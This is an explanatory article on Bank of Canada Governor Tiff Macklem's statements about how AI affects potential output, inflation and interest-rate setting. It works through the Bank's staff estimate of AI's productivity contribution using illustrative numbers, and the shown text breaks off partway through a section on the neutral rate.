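# Tiff Macklem on AI, inflation, potential output and monetary policy

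## The Bank of Canada's task and what Macklem has said about AI

Tiff Macklem is the Governor of the Bank of Canada, which sets interest rates to try to keep inflation at 2% a year. In *Artificial intelligence, the economy and central banking*, a 2024 speech to a conference of economists in Toronto, he argued that AI should eventually let the economy grow faster without pushing up prices, but that spending on AI might add to inflation before then. AI can change both how much Canada is able to produce and how much people and firms want to buy, and the Bank has to choose an interest rate before anyone can measure either effect with much confidence.

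Macklem first joined the Bank as a researcher in 1984, the year he took his master's degree at Western University. In *Macklem is stepping aside after a career of consummate public service*, a column for the Canadian business outlet The Logic, Carmichael (2026) credits him with contributing to the research that eventually made Canada the second country to set interest rates by an inflation target. His interest in AI predates the governorship. While he was dean of the Rotman School of Management at the University of Toronto, the school enlarged its Creative Destruction Lab, a programme for start-ups that work on machine learning and other science-based technologies. In 2016 he predicted that almost every company would have an AI strategy within ten years, as Hemmadi recalled in *Canada will have to wait for AI productivity boost* (2024). His seven-year term as Governor began on 3 June 2020,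 according to the Bank of Canada's profile, *Tiff Macklem*, and on 16 November 2026 he announced that he would retire when it ends in June 2027.

The Governing Council, a committee that Macklem chairs, sets interest rates. The Bank publishes its forecast every quarter in the Monetary Policy Report, and its economists also publish research under their own names, with a notice that the views are theirs. A remark by Macklem about AI therefore carries a different authority from a published forecast or a staff estimate on the same subject.

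### How a 2% target works

The Bank of Canada and the federal government set the inflation target in a joint agreement, which they renew every five years. The Bank's *Canada’s monetary policy framework in a world of supply-driven trade-offs* (2026) explains that the Bank aims for 2%, the midpoint of a band from 1% to 3%, and has some flexibility about how long it takes to return inflation to target after a shock. The 2026 renewal kept the 2% target. Macklem had defended it in December 2025, when he called flexible inflation targeting more successful and more durable than anything before it, as reported in Advisor.ca's *Bank of Canada inflation target won’t change in 2026 mandate review*. He gave the full case for keeping the target in *Canada’s monetary policy framework* (2026), a speech of 24 November.

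A central bank influences the balance between what people want to buy and what the economy can make, since it cannot set the price of groceries or rent itself. An invented economy with round numbers illustrates how this works.

Potential output is the most an economy can produce sustainably while inflation stays at the 2% target. Suppose it is $1,000 billion a year, and over the next year hours worked rise by 0.5% and labour productivity (output per hour worked) rises by 1%. Potential output then grows by about 1.5%, to $1,015 billion. Macklem used the same two ingredients in 2024, the supply of labour and its productivity. He applied the word "potential" to the growth rate (1.5% here), though economists often use it for the level ($1,015 billion).

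The output gap is actual output minus potential output. If potential output is $1,015 billion and spending by households, firms, governments and foreign customers raises actual output to $1,025 billion, the gap is plus $10 billion, or about 1% of potential. Firms then pay overtime, compete for scarce staff and find that customers will accept higher prices, so inflation tends to rise above 2%. If actual output is $1,005 billion instead, the gap is about minus 1%, which puts downward pressure on inflation.

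The Bank moves its policy rate to close a gap. The policy rate is its target for the overnight rate, at which financial institutions lend to one another for a day, and borrowing costs for households and firms tend to follow it. A policy rate restrains spending when it is above the neutral rate and encourages spending when it is below. The neutral rate is the policy rate that would prevail in the long run with output at potential and inflation at target. If the neutral rate is 3%, the Bank might set its policy rate at 3.5% when the gap is plus 1%, so that some people put off a purchase or an investment, and at 2.5% when the gap is minus 1%.

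Nobody can observe potential output or the neutral rate. Statisticians measure what the economy produced, but the Bank has to estimate what it could have produced without extra inflation, so the output gap is also an estimate. Suppose actual output is $1,025 billion and the Bank estimates potential output at the same figure, when it is really $1,015 billion. The Bank would see no gap and leave the policy rate at 3%, and inflation would rise. A new technology with unknown effects on productivity makes the Bank more likely to overestimate or underestimate potential output.

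### Where AI enters the chain

Macklem expected AI to affect potential output mainly through productivity. If workers produce more per hour, wages and spending can rise without extra inflation. But firms have to build data centres, buy equipment and hire specialists before they see most of the benefit, and that spending adds to demand straight away. The table below uses the same invented economy to show why the order of events matters. In the first row, AI has no effect and spending grows in line with potential output. In the second, AI adds $10 billion to spending and only $3 billion to what the economy can produce. The third row reverses the two amounts.

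| Case | Potential output | Actual output | Output gap | Pull on inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect from AI | $1,015 billion | $1,015 billion | 0% | None |
| Spending on AI runs ahead | $1,018 billion | $1,025 billion | +0.7% | Up |
| Productivity gains run ahead | $1,025 billion | $1,018 billion | −0.7% | Down |

Macklem thought in 2024 that the near term could look something like the second row. The third row would not last indefinitely either. Higher productivity raises wages and profits, people spend the extra income, and the Bank can lower its policy rate to help demand catch up. Once demand catches up, inflation returns to 2% in a larger economy. A lasting gain from AI would therefore raise how much Canada produces at 2% inflation, but would affect inflation itself only temporarily.

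AI may also change how strongly inflation responds to a gap of a given size. Economists call the relation between economic slack and inflation the Phillips curve. Macklem cited evidence that digitally intensive firms change their prices more often than others, which would make the curve steeper. For example, a 1% gap that used to add 0.2 percentage points to inflation might now add 0.3. But he added that where competition is fierce, firms may make smaller price changes to stay close to their rivals' prices, which would flatten the curve.

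Macklem did not discuss AI's plausible effect on the neutral rate in his 2024 speech. If firms expect AI to make investment more profitable, they will want to borrow more at any given interest rate, and households that expect higher incomes may save less. Both would push the neutral rate up. In the example, if the neutral rate rose from 3% to 3.5%, a policy rate of 3.5% that the Bank had set to slow the economy would no longer do so. AI could also lower the neutral rate, for instance if most of its gains went to people who save a large part of their income.

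### From a subject for research to a structural force

Macklem's main public statements that bear on AI run as follows:

- 20 September 2024: in his first speech on AI, he said that it should raise productivity over many years and might add to inflation in the meantime.
- 5 February 2026: Macklem (2026), in *Structural change*, named AI as one of three forces transforming the Canadian economy.
- 21 September 2026: Macklem (2026), in *Navigating uncertainty and adapting to change*, described how households and businesses had adapted to structural forces.
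- 24 November 2026: he told Carmichael (2026), in *Macklem steels the Bank of Canada for a more shock-prone world*, that AI makes stock markets volatile because it is hard to value.

In 2024 Macklem spoke largely as someone who needed more evidence. He compared the policy-maker's position to entering a dark room, where it is sensible to feel your way and look for the light switch, and he asked academics and businesses to study how AI spreads and how it affects workers and prices. Little of this yet showed up in the Bank's measure of the economy. According to Hemmadi, he told a questioner that day that most companies were trying AI on lower-risk tasks and keeping it away from anything that brought in revenue. In a footnote, he said that larger risks, including whether AI remains under human control, were beyond the economic and financial realm of central banks, and he left them to computer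 scientists, ethicists, businesses and governments.

By February 2026 Macklem counted advances in AI among three structural changes under way in the economy, along with the turn to protectionism in the United States and slower population growth. He defined structural change as a lasting change in the level or composition of economic activity that alters what and how much Canada can produce at full capacity without causing inflation. Swings in oil prices, exchange rates or business confidence do not qualify because they are temporary.

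The output gap is the difference between actual and potential output, and growth figures alone don't show whether there is one. If the invented economy produces $1,005 billion because customers have temporarily stopped buying, potential output is still $1,015 billion, and a lower policy rate can help close the $10 billion gap. If tariffs have made the economy permanently less efficient and potential output has itself fallen to $1,005 billion, there is no gap to close, and cheaper borrowing would mostly raise prices.

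Macklem expected two of the three forces, US tariffs and slower population growth, to lower the path of potential output, and he hoped that the third, AI, would eventually raise it. Canada's labour force had grown by almost 1.5% a year on average for 20 years, but in February the Bank forecast that it would hardly grow at all over the next few years. When hours worked don't grow, potential output can grow only as fast as productivity. This gives the Bank more reason to care about AI, even though the technology's benefits are still mostly prospective.

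Macklem's view of the labour market also changed. In 2024 he judged that digitalization and the commercialization of AI had probably created more jobs in Canada than they had destroyed. He pointed to employment in computer systems design and related services, which had grown 48% since the end of 2019, compared with 6% in the rest of the economy. This is a rough proxy, since the category includes much besides AI. In 2026 he still saw little effect on overall employment but reported some early signs of trouble. The chance of finding a job had fallen much more in occupations exposed to AI than in others, and entry-level positions made up a smaller share of vacancies. He did not attribute youth unemployment to AI, because trade and demographic changes were affecting the labour market at the same time. That caution seems right, because comparing more and less exposed occupations cannot by itself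 show why their outcomes differ.

Macklem's view of how quickly change would come barely shifted. In 2024 he said AI had the hallmarks of a general-purpose technology, one that spreads through the whole economy as electricity did, and noted that such technologies take years to spread. In February 2026 he cited a Statistics Canada survey in which 12% of businesses used AI to produce or deliver goods and services, and he expected the recovery in productivity and potential output from this restructuring to take "years, not quarters". He also did not think interest rates would do much to speed up AI adoption. According to the Bank of Canada's plain-language summary of the speech, monetary policy can ease the transition but cannot change its outcome.

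*The AI transformation* (2026), an explainer the Bank of Canada published for the public in September, said that AI was reshaping the economy but that its impact on output and jobs remained uncertain. Two months later, Macklem told Carmichael that markets were struggling to price "something we've never had before".

Although AI had come to be treated as a structural force, it did not dominate the Bank's decisions. Much of Macklem's Halifax speech in September 2026 was about trade and energy. Central Banking's *Canadian households and firms adapting to volatility* (2026) led with his remark that the country had been through "several stages of grief" over open trade with the United States. He warned that new US tariffs, if they stayed in place, could roughly halve economic growth in the fourth quarter, to below 1%, according to The Canadian Press' *Macklem says U.S. trade unpredictability could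 set back recent economic progress* (2026). War in the Middle East was also pushing up oil prices, and the Bank raised its policy rate in October amid soaring energy costs. In November Macklem said that economic shocks were likely to become larger and more frequent, as Global News reported in *Global economic shocks ‘likely to be larger, more frequent,’ BoC’s Macklem says* (2026). AI's contribution to potential output will come more slowly, and on Macklem's own timetable most of it will arrive after he has left the Bank.

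## Estimating how much AI adds to what Canada can produce

Macklem expected AI to raise potential output mainly through productivity, so in 2024 he asked how large the effect would be and when it would arrive. He could estimate the timing roughly from history. General-purpose technologies take years to spread, and their first applications usually matter less than the new businesses and business models that come later.

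Macklem had encouraging evidence from individual workplaces about the size of AI's effect on productivity. Researchers had found that German companies using AI were more productive, that consultants at a global firm worked better and faster with it, and that programmers could finish some coding tasks in half the time. But no one can tell from a study of one workplace what will happen across an economy that also includes farms, hospitals and building sites.

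Macklem also asked whether AI would speed up productivity growth. Productivity was already rising before AI because of a long series of innovations, including the sewing machine and telecommunications. If AI is just the next in that series, it will keep productivity growing at its usual pace, and a forecaster who adds AI's contribution to the past trend will count some of it twice.

### Two forecasts from 2024

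Macklem contrasted two forecasts for the following decade. Goldman Sachs, an investment bank, estimated that AI could automate 25% of all work tasks in the United States and raise total factor productivity (TFP) by 9% over that period. TFP growth is output growth that increases in labour or capital don't explain, and economists usually attribute it to better technology and efficiency. Macklem said a similar sustained gain in Canada would raise average income per person by roughly $4,000 a year. MIT economist Daron Acemoglu expected only a modest effect in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*.

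The two disagreed partly because Acemoglu thought AI could effectively automate fewer tasks. But automation itself accounts for less than half of the Goldman Sachs figure. The rest comes from people who lose low-productivity jobs to AI and move to more productive ones, and from new products and services. Acemoglu also allowed for harms, such as worse internet addiction and more capable criminals, which could cancel a substantial part of the benefit. Much of the gap between the two estimates therefore depends on what people and firms do after AI has taken over a task, and studies of call centres or programmers offer little evidence on that.

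### How many Canadian businesses use AI

Both forecasts depend on firms adopting AI. In February 2026, Macklem cited Statistics Canada's 12% figure and the Bank's own Business Leaders' Pulse survey, in which 8% of firms reported significant use of AI in their operations and another 11% planned to start within a year.

In the Bank's December 2025 survey, which drew 314 responses, another 21% of firms reported moderate use of AI and 29% reported very infrequent or experimental use (Chawla and Arnburg, 2026, *Survey Evidence on Firm AI Adoption and its Implications*). In total, about 58% of firms were using AI in some way, roughly seven times the share with significant use. Surveys disagree in large part because they define AI use differently. One by the accounting firm KPMG, which covers broader uses of AI, puts adoption in Canada above 90%.

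The share of Canadian businesses using AI soon rose above Macklem's figure of 12%. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) put it at 19.2% in the spring of 2026, up from 12.2% a year earlier and 6.1% in 2024. Use ranged from 42.3% of businesses in information and cultural industries to 4.5% in agriculture, forestry, fishing and hunting. Firms were also using AI for more demanding work. Among businesses that used AI, the share with AI-based decision-making systems rose from 5.7% to 13.7% in a year, which is an increase from about 0.7% to 2.6% of all businesses.

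More businesses also plan to use AI. About one in four expected to use it within the next 12 months, according to HCAMag's *Canadian employers remain optimistic about 12-month outlook*, which reported Statistics Canada's results for the third quarter of 2026. A year earlier the share was 14.5%. Still, 52.7% had no such plans, and Investment Executive's *Businesses cheery ahead of trade spat* reported that 79.1% of these businesses saw no application for AI in their industry. A survey by the development bank BDC found that 69% of small and medium-sized firms rarely or never use AI, as McIntyre (2026) reported in November in *BDC launches programs to test Canadian AI tools in small businesses*.

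These percentages are shares of businesses, so a shop with three employees counts as much as a national bank. Statistics Canada found that 27.8% of businesses with 100 or more employees used AI, which suggests that a measure weighted by employment would be somewhat higher than 19.2%. Comparable figures may also soon stop being published. Friesen (2026), in *Half of Canadian businesses aren't buying the AI story*, called the third-quarter survey Statistics Canada's last of its kind, and the agency's new programme for measuring AI use will publish its first business statistics in 2027.

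Michelle Alexopoulos, an external deputy governor who sits on the Governing Council, reviewed the earlier adoption figures in a May 2026 speech, *AI is knocking* (Alexopoulos, 2026). She was more guarded than Macklem about calling AI a general-purpose technology. She said it had many of the characteristics but not yet all of them, and might level off as a powerful tool for particular tasks or sectors. Because adoption was concentrated in a few sectors, she expected significant gains to take time to appear in overall productivity data. But she said the Bank was already building limited gains into its estimates of potential output.

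### How the Bank's economists reach 0.2 points a year

The Governing Council published an estimate of those gains in April 2026. The Bank of Canada's *Potential output and the nominal neutral rate of interest* (2026), an appendix to the Monetary Policy Report, projects that AI will add an average of 0.2 percentage points a year to growth in potential output from 2026 to 2028. *Potential output in Canada* (Chernoff, Houle and colleagues, 2026), a staff paper, gives the calculation. It explains that Bank staff treated AI only as an upside risk in 2025 but moved it into the main forecast because firms and workers were using it more.

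They adapted a method of Acemoglu's that multiplies four numbers:

TFP gain = 0.29 × 0.45 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.02, or 2% over ten years

Of every $100 of Canadian output, $29, or 29% of GDP, comes from tasks exposed to AI, meaning those it could affect given its present abilities. According to a Bank of Canada staff article, the Bank's economists measure exposure with an index that scores each occupation by its tasks and also takes ethics and regulation into account. Receptionists score high, while roofers score low. Judges also score low, even though AI could technically do much of their work, because relying on it alone for rulings would be unethical. The average score across Canadian jobs was 0.29 in 2025. Chernoff and colleagues use the same number as a share of GDP, which is accurate only if exposed jobs contribute about as much to output as other jobs do.

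Firms won't use AI for a task if it costs more than it saves. The staff assume that using AI would save money on 45% of exposed tasks, which reduces the $29 to about $13. Their sources differ most on this share, and the staff chose a value between Acemoglu's 23% and the 60% that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used in *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?* (2024).

AI saves labour in this calculation, and labour receives 57% of the income from exposed work, or about $7.40. Following Acemoglu, the staff assume that AI cuts those labour costs by 27%, or $2. If Canada can make the same $100 of output with $2 less of labour, it can use that labour elsewhere and produce about 2% more in total. Spread evenly over ten years, the gain is 0.2 percentage points a year.

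The formula has no term for new products or for workers moving to more productive jobs, the two effects that account for most of the Goldman Sachs estimate. With the same exposure and labour share, the formula would give 9% only if AI paid for itself on every exposed task and cut labour costs on those tasks by 54%.

For their upside case, Chernoff and colleagues raise the profitable share to 0.6, the value from Aghion and Bunel, and the cost saving to 0.4, towards the top of Aghion and Bunel's range. The table shows the effect of changing each number while holding exposure and the labour share constant. The last row uses Acemoglu's profitable share in the Canadian formula.

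| Case | Share of exposed tasks where AI pays | Saving in labour costs | TFP gain over ten years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff base case | 0.45 | 0.27 | 2.0% | 0.20 points |
| Higher profitable share only | 0.60 | 0.27 | 2.7% | 0.27 points |
| Higher cost saving only | 0.45 | 0.40 | 3.0% | 0.30 points |
| Staff upside case | 0.60 | 0.40 | 4.0% | 0.40 points |
| Acemoglu's profitable share | 0.23 | 0.27 | 1.0% | 0.10 points |

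The staff's downside case reflects a separate risk, that people who lose their jobs to AI struggle to find new ones. Chernoff and colleagues start from an estimate that workers in more exposed occupations face an unemployment risk 1.2 percentage points higher than others do. About 29% of occupations are exposed, and 29% of 1.2 is roughly 0.3, which the staff take as the most percentage points that AI could add to the trend unemployment rate. With that many fewer people at work, potential output would be 0.3% to 0.4% lower, or about 0.1 points a year when spread over 2026–29. AI's net contribution would then be about 0.1 points a year. The 1.2-point estimate is uncertain. The staff article on exposure estimates that this gap has risen by a related figure of 0.9 points since 2015–19, but cautions that the pandemic, immigration and trade also affected the labour market over those years.

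### What 0.2 points means for a slow-growing economy

The Governing Council expects potential output to grow by 1.2% in 2026, 1.3% in 2027 and 1.5% in 2028. AI accounts for about one-seventh of that growth. The Bank expects trend labour input to fall by 0.3% in 2026 and hardly change in the following two years, so nearly all the growth will come from productivity. Most of that will come from capital deepening, a rise in the equipment, buildings and software available per hour worked. Slower population growth contributes to capital deepening because fewer workers share the existing stock.

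US tariffs offset about as much growth in Canada's potential output as AI adds. Chernoff and colleagues estimate that the tariffs will lower that growth by an average of 0.2 percentage points a year over 2026–28, as affected firms scrap equipment and invest less and displaced workers move to other industries. The Governing Council judged that AI's boost to global potential output would outweigh the drag from tariffs, and it revised global potential growth up by about 0.2 percentage points a year. *Assessing global potential output growth* (De Munnik, Hess and colleagues, 2026) puts that growth at just above 3%.

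Studies that Macklem cited in February 2026 credit information technology with adding 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points to Canada's annual productivity growth in the 1990s, two to three times the staff's figure for AI. The staff's upside case for AI only reaches the bottom of that range. The comparison is loose because the staff's formula measures only TFP, while the studies cover productivity growth more generally.

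### Whether the estimate is too low

Chernoff and colleagues call their estimate conservative compared with others in the recent literature, although they also place it in the middle of the range for advanced economies. One reason for their caution is Canada's record with information technology. When the technology spread in the early to mid-2000s, labour productivity grew much more slowly in Canada than in the United States, partly because Canadian firms invested less in it. The staff assume that AI will follow the same pattern, though they note that Canadian firms can use data centres in other countries and may not need to build as much themselves. The Logic reported that Canadian firms have also been slow to install robots and adopt generative AI. In early 2024, the Bank called the country's weak productivity an emergency, according to Insurance Journal's report on the Alexopoulos speech.

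The staff also note that AI had so far produced only subdued gains in total productivity across advanced economies. Macklem likewise said in February that it was too early to see a significant effect in Canada. Nine months later, Global News' *AI is not adding to Canada’s GDP* (2026) reported an analysis that found no net effect on the country's GDP and linked this to slower adoption.

This evidence bears mainly on timing, which is the crudest part of the staff's method. They spread the ten-year gain evenly, although Macklem and Alexopoulos both expect AI's benefits to build up slowly. If only a quarter of the 2% arrived in the first five years, AI would add 0.1 percentage points a year in that period and 0.3 points a year in the next five. The staff's ten-year total would still be correct, but their forecast of AI's contribution in 2026–28, which the Bank uses to set interest rates now,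 would be double the true figure.

One reason to think 0.2 is too low is that its inputs are old. The 27% cost saving comes from an April 2024 paper, and the low and high values for the profitable share also date from that year. AI has become far more capable since then. The exposure score is more recent, but it too reflects what AI can do today, and the staff say their estimates leave out future advances. Even their upside case keeps exposure at 0.29, so it allows for no increase in the number of tasks AI can affect. Better AI would probably raise exposure, the profitable share and the cost saving together. Because the formula multiplies the three, raising each by a quarter would nearly double the ten-year gain, from 2% to 3.9%.

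Workers' own reports also suggest larger gains. Alexopoulos cited a survey by the job site Indeed in which 57% of Canadians who use AI at work said it saved them one to two hours a day, and another 22% said three to five hours. The staff's formula implies that after ten years AI will save about 3.5% of all labour, or 17 minutes of an eight-hour day for the average worker. If one worker in five saved an hour and a half a day, the average saving would already be that large. A gain of that size should be visible in the productivity data by now, so the reports probably overstate what employers get. People may misjudge the time they save, and some told Indeed that they used the saved time to improve their work-life balance.

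Adoption is also moving faster than the staff's caution might suggest. Macklem said in October 2025 that AI was spreading faster than earlier transformative technologies, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Bank of Canada governor says AI could be both good and bad* (2025). The share of businesses using AI has tripled in two years, but four in five still do not use it to produce goods or deliver services. Better models add little to potential output until firms use them, so the case for a figure above 0.2 is stronger for the 2030s than for the next two years.

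An error in either direction would matter to the Bank well before then. If AI adds 0.4 points a year from 2026 onwards while the Bank counts on 0.2, potential output will be about 0.6% higher than the Bank thinks by the end of 2028. In an economy that produces $1,000 billion a year, the Bank would wrongly regard $6 billion of spending as inflationary.

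## Judging whether AI raises inflation before it lowers it

The Bank's economists expect AI to add about 0.2 percentage points a year to growth in potential output. Whether that lowers inflation depends on how much AI adds to spending over the same years. In his 2024 speech, Macklem said that companies were already investing heavily in AI, that rising share prices and a hiring boom for people with AI skills were supporting consumption, and that new data centres were using a great deal of electricity. He was still looking for the new products and business models that would transform productivity. Because the added demand was arriving before the productivity gains, he thought AI might add to inflation at first.

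### The argument in numbers

Macklem gave no figures for this, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose an economy starts with no output gap. In the first year, spending on AI adds 0.5% to demand and AI adds 0.2% to capacity, so the output gap rises by 0.3 percentage points. Over the next three years, the spending boom slows and the productivity gains build up, while the central bank leaves its policy unchanged.

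| Year | AI adds to demand | AI adds to capacity | Change in output gap | Output gap at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.2% | +0.3 points | +0.3% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 0.3% | +0.1 points | +0.4% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 0.4% | −0.2 points | +0.2% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 0.5% | −0.4 points | −0.2% |

From year 3, AI adds more to capacity each year than to demand. But inflation responds to the cumulative gap between the two, which is still positive at the end of that year, so AI starts to pull inflation down only during year 4. Slower productivity gains would delay this. If AI added 0.2% to capacity every year, the gap would still be +0.4% at the end of year 4.

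Demand grows more slowly in the later years even though companies have not cancelled any data centres. A company that spends $10 billion on construction this year and $10 billion next year keeps demand high in the second year but does not raise it further. The finished buildings, however, keep adding to what the economy can produce.

The effect on inflation is small in this example. If a 1% gap adds 0.2 percentage points to inflation, the peak gap of 0.4% adds only 0.08 points. In an economy that starts with a gap of −1%, the same boom would raise the gap to −0.6%, which would still pull inflation below target, but less strongly. So even if Macklem is right about the direction of the effect, it could be hard to detect in the inflation figures.

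### The boom in the United States

The United States comes closest to the conditions Macklem described. The Bank of Canada's *Monetary Policy Report* (July 2026) estimated that the US economy had grown by about 2.5% in the first half of the year and credited AI spending for strong business investment. Consumption was also solid, especially among richer households that had gained from tax cuts and rising financial wealth. US inflation rose from 2.9% early in the year to 4.1% by May.

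The Council attributed this to war, although it might look like the effect Macklem expected. The war had closed the Strait of Hormuz, disrupting oil shipments and making gasoline much more expensive. The Council still expected US inflation of around 3.5% at the end of the year because of the war's lingering costs, past tariff increases and persistently high inflation in services. In January, too, the Bank had attributed pressure on US prices to tariffs and named AI investment as a driver of US growth, according to the text of its statement on investingLive.

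AI spending is most likely to affect inflation in services, because richer households buy a lot of them and the country cannot easily import more when demand rises. But the Council did not estimate how much of US services inflation came from AI, and it described the labour market as balanced, which suggests the economy was not badly short of workers. The US evidence so far supports Macklem's claims about demand more than his claims about inflation.

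China's experience suggests that spare capacity strongly affects whether AI raises inflation. China exported large amounts of AI-related products in the first half of 2026, yet its inflation was only 1% in June, which the Council attributed to persistent excess capacity.

### How the boom reaches Canada

Canada has had spare capacity as well. The Bank estimated the country's output gap at between −1.5% and −0.5% in both the third quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. Any demand that AI added in Canada over that period helped to use idle workers and equipment without pushing the economy beyond its potential.

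AI investment within Canada has been too weak to do more than partly offset the effect of trade uncertainty. In October 2025 Macklem told reporters that this uncertainty was keeping businesses from investing and hiring, but that the AI boom had been a "countervailing force", Investment Executive reported. Business investment still fell sharply in the second quarter, and the Bank of Canada estimated that it was falling again in the second half of the year, according to that month's *Monetary Policy Report* (2025). Part of what Canadian firms spend on AI also goes abroad. If a firm spends $100 million on a data centre, including $60 million on imported servers, only $40 million adds to demand for Canadian output.

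The hiring boom that Macklem saw in 2024 has not tightened the wider labour market either. Unemployment was 6.5% in June 2026, and wages were growing by just under 3% a year.

Exports probably bring more AI-related demand to Canada. The Bank of Canada expected rising US investment in AI to increase orders for Canadian raw materials, metal products and electrical equipment. In July it forecast that exports would add 0.5 percentage points to Canada's growth in 2026, after forecasting in April that they would subtract 0.2 points. AI and energy were two reasons for the higher forecast, but the Bank did not say how much each contributed.

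The Bank judged that high share prices and one-time government payments had also supported Canadian consumer spending in the second quarter of 2026. A year earlier, household spending had grown faster than income, and the saving rate had fallen from 7.2% to 5% in nine months. But borrowing costs were also falling then, and AI is only one of the things that move share prices.

AI's clearest effect on Canadian prices comes through imported equipment. In July 2026 the Bank said that strong global demand tied to the AI boom was pushing up the price of computer equipment, one of a few durable goods behind slightly above-normal inflation in goods other than food and energy. All durable goods, including cars and furniture, make up 13% of the consumer price basket, so computers alone cannot add much to total inflation. Gasoline, by comparison, added about 1.4 percentage points at its peak in the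 second quarter. Without gasoline, inflation was close to 2%.

Computer prices also rose for a different reason from the one in Macklem's 2024 argument. He was concerned that demand would outgrow supply, but Canada still had slack in 2026. Buyers around the world had bid up the price of the computers Canada imports, which can happen even when the Canadian economy is weak. Higher prices may also delay the productivity gains from AI, since a firm with a fixed AI budget can buy fewer machines.

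AI may also have raised import prices by weakening the Canadian dollar. The dollar had fallen to about 71 US cents by July, partly because US bond yields had risen relative to Canadian ones. The Bank linked the rise in US yields partly to stronger growth than expected, and AI investment was contributing to that growth. The Bank did not connect AI to the weaker dollar, and the size of any effect is unknown.

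The pressure on electricity that Macklem mentioned is less evident. Electricity makes up 1.7% of the consumer basket, so a 10% increase in its price would directly add 0.17 percentage points to inflation, and businesses might pass on some of their own higher bills. But in July the Bank did not name data centres as a source of Canadian inflation. It attributed a slight increase in North American natural gas prices, which affect the cost of generating power, to air conditioning and gas exports. When it raised its policy rate in October, it said it was concerned that soaring energy costs would fuel broader inflation, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Bank of Canada raises key interest rate, says another hike possible* (2026).

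### If investors lose confidence in AI

Macklem's argument assumes that the spending boom continues until productivity catches up. In October 2025, BNN Bloomberg reported, he said that AI might affect commerce and living standards as computers and the internet did, but might also eliminate many existing jobs. The Bank warned the same day that a significant reassessment of AI's performance could sharply lower share prices, damage consumer confidence in the United States and Canada, and cause a widespread downturn.

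Share prices are sensitive to such a reassessment because they depend on profits many years away. In November 2026 Macklem told Carmichael that disruptive technology is "hard to value", and a textbook formula shows how much that can matter:

share price = next year's dividend ÷ (required return − dividend growth)

If a share will pay a $1 dividend next year, investors require an 8% return and they expect dividends to grow by 5% a year forever, the share is worth $1 ÷ (0.08 − 0.05), or about $33. If expected growth falls to 4%, the share is worth $25, a quarter less, even though the company's current profits have not changed.

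A large fall in share prices would reduce demand. Households would feel poorer and spend less. Technology companies would find it harder to raise money and might cancel data centres, and Canadian suppliers of metals and electrical equipment would then lose some orders. Lenders might also become more cautious with borrowers who have nothing to do with AI.

Suppose AI-related spending falls in year 2 of the illustrative economy, subtracting 0.6% from demand instead of adding 0.4%. Firms still learn to use the systems they have already bought, so capacity grows by 0.2%. The output gap then drops by 0.8 points, from +0.3% to −0.5%. AI would lower inflation two years earlier than in the original example, but through lost sales and jobs.

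In 2024, Macklem mentioned two ways AI could make such a downturn worse. AI speeds up financial markets, which could amplify herd behaviour and severe runs. He also cited a warning from Gita Gopinath, then a senior official at the International Monetary Fund, that widespread use of AI could deepen job losses in the next recession. She noted that in earlier downturns, most of the jobs lost to automation disappeared in the first year and never came back.

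The Bank of Canada still listed a correction among the downside risks to inflation in July 2026, though it ranked trade with the United States and the war in the Middle East as more important. In its US forecast, the Bank assumed that strong AI investment and the related gains in share prices would continue. Technology shares had been volatile all year, but global share prices overall remained high.

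A loss of confidence in AI could also raise inflation later. If investors sold their shares because AI was less productive than they had hoped, the Bank would probably have overestimated potential output too. In July it counted weaker productivity growth as an upside risk to inflation, because the economy would have less slack than the Bank thought. The fall in demand would probably matter more at first, since share prices and orders can collapse within weeks, while disappointing productivity reduces capacity only gradually.

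### How firms set their prices

Macklem separately argues that digital firms make the Phillips curve steeper because they change prices more often. He bases this on a 2017 study of online markets by Gorodnichenko and Talavera. The study predates generative AI, so it supports a point about digital selling, which Macklem extended to AI. The reasoning is plausible. A shop that has to print new labels will put off a price change until it is worth the trouble, while an online seller can use software to track its stock and its rivals and change a price the same day. When more firms work this way, changes in demand affect prices sooner.

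A steeper curve makes inflation more volatile in both directions. Suppose the output gap swings between +1% and −1%. If each 1% of gap moves inflation by 0.2 percentage points, inflation varies between 1.8% and 2.2%. If each 1% moves it by 0.3 points, inflation varies between 1.7% and 2.3%, although the average is still 2%. Larger shocks would widen the range further. Macklem said in 2024 that a steeper curve and larger shocks together could make inflation more volatile than in the 25 years before the pandemic. This is more of a concern because he warned in November 2026, as Global News reported, that shocks would become larger and more frequent.

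Macklem cautioned in a footnote that strong competition could flatten the curve instead. An online seller might change its prices every day but only by a few cents, to stay close to its rivals. Something similar may have happened in Canada in 2026, though not because of AI. The Bank thought that competition and weak demand could make it harder than usual for businesses to pass the costs of the war on to customers.

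Macklem also described two ways AI might change competition. Start-ups that use AI intensively could undercut established companies and take market share from them, which would lower prices. Or a handful of companies could come to dominate their markets and charge more. He found the second case easy to imagine, since a few "superstar firms" already dominate their sectors. He said competition authorities would need to keep pace.

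Market power raises inflation only while that power is growing. Suppose companies that sell a tenth of what consumers buy increase their mark-up on costs from 10% to 15% over five years. Their prices rise by about 4.5% in total, which adds roughly 0.09 percentage points a year to inflation. After that, their prices stay high but stop adding to inflation.

Macklem expected any price war to come early and any monopoly power later. These effects would run in the opposite order to those in his argument about demand and supply, in which AI raises inflation before lowering it. Start-ups that cut prices could offset some of the early inflation from AI spending. If a few companies then dominated their markets, they could keep part of the later productivity gains as profit and pass on less of the fall in costs to consumers.

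## Setting the interest rate when AI's effects are uncertain

The Bank of Canada has to set its policy rate using uncertain estimates of how much AI adds to capacity and to spending. Faster productivity growth complicates this decision because it gives the Bank one reason to lower the rate and another to raise it.

### Why faster productivity growth pulls interest rates two ways

The Bank could cut its interest rate if AI lets firms produce more before their customers spend more, because a negative output gap would open and inflation would tend to fall. Alexopoulos said in May 2026 that a true general-purpose technology would bring stronger productivity and less pressure on inflation.

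The case for a higher rate rests on the neutral rate, which rises if the prospect of gains from AI leads firms to borrow more and households to save less. According to Alexopoulos, AI-related investment by the top US technology firms doubled from roughly US$200 billion in 2024 to about US$400 billion in 2025. A textbook growth model puts the household side in one line:

change in neutral rate = θ × change in long-run growth of income per person

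Here θ (theta) measures how strongly people prefer steady spending. The stronger that preference, the more of their future income they try to spend today. A lasting rise of 0.2 percentage points in growth raises the neutral rate by 0.2 points if θ is 1 and by 0.4 points if θ is 2.

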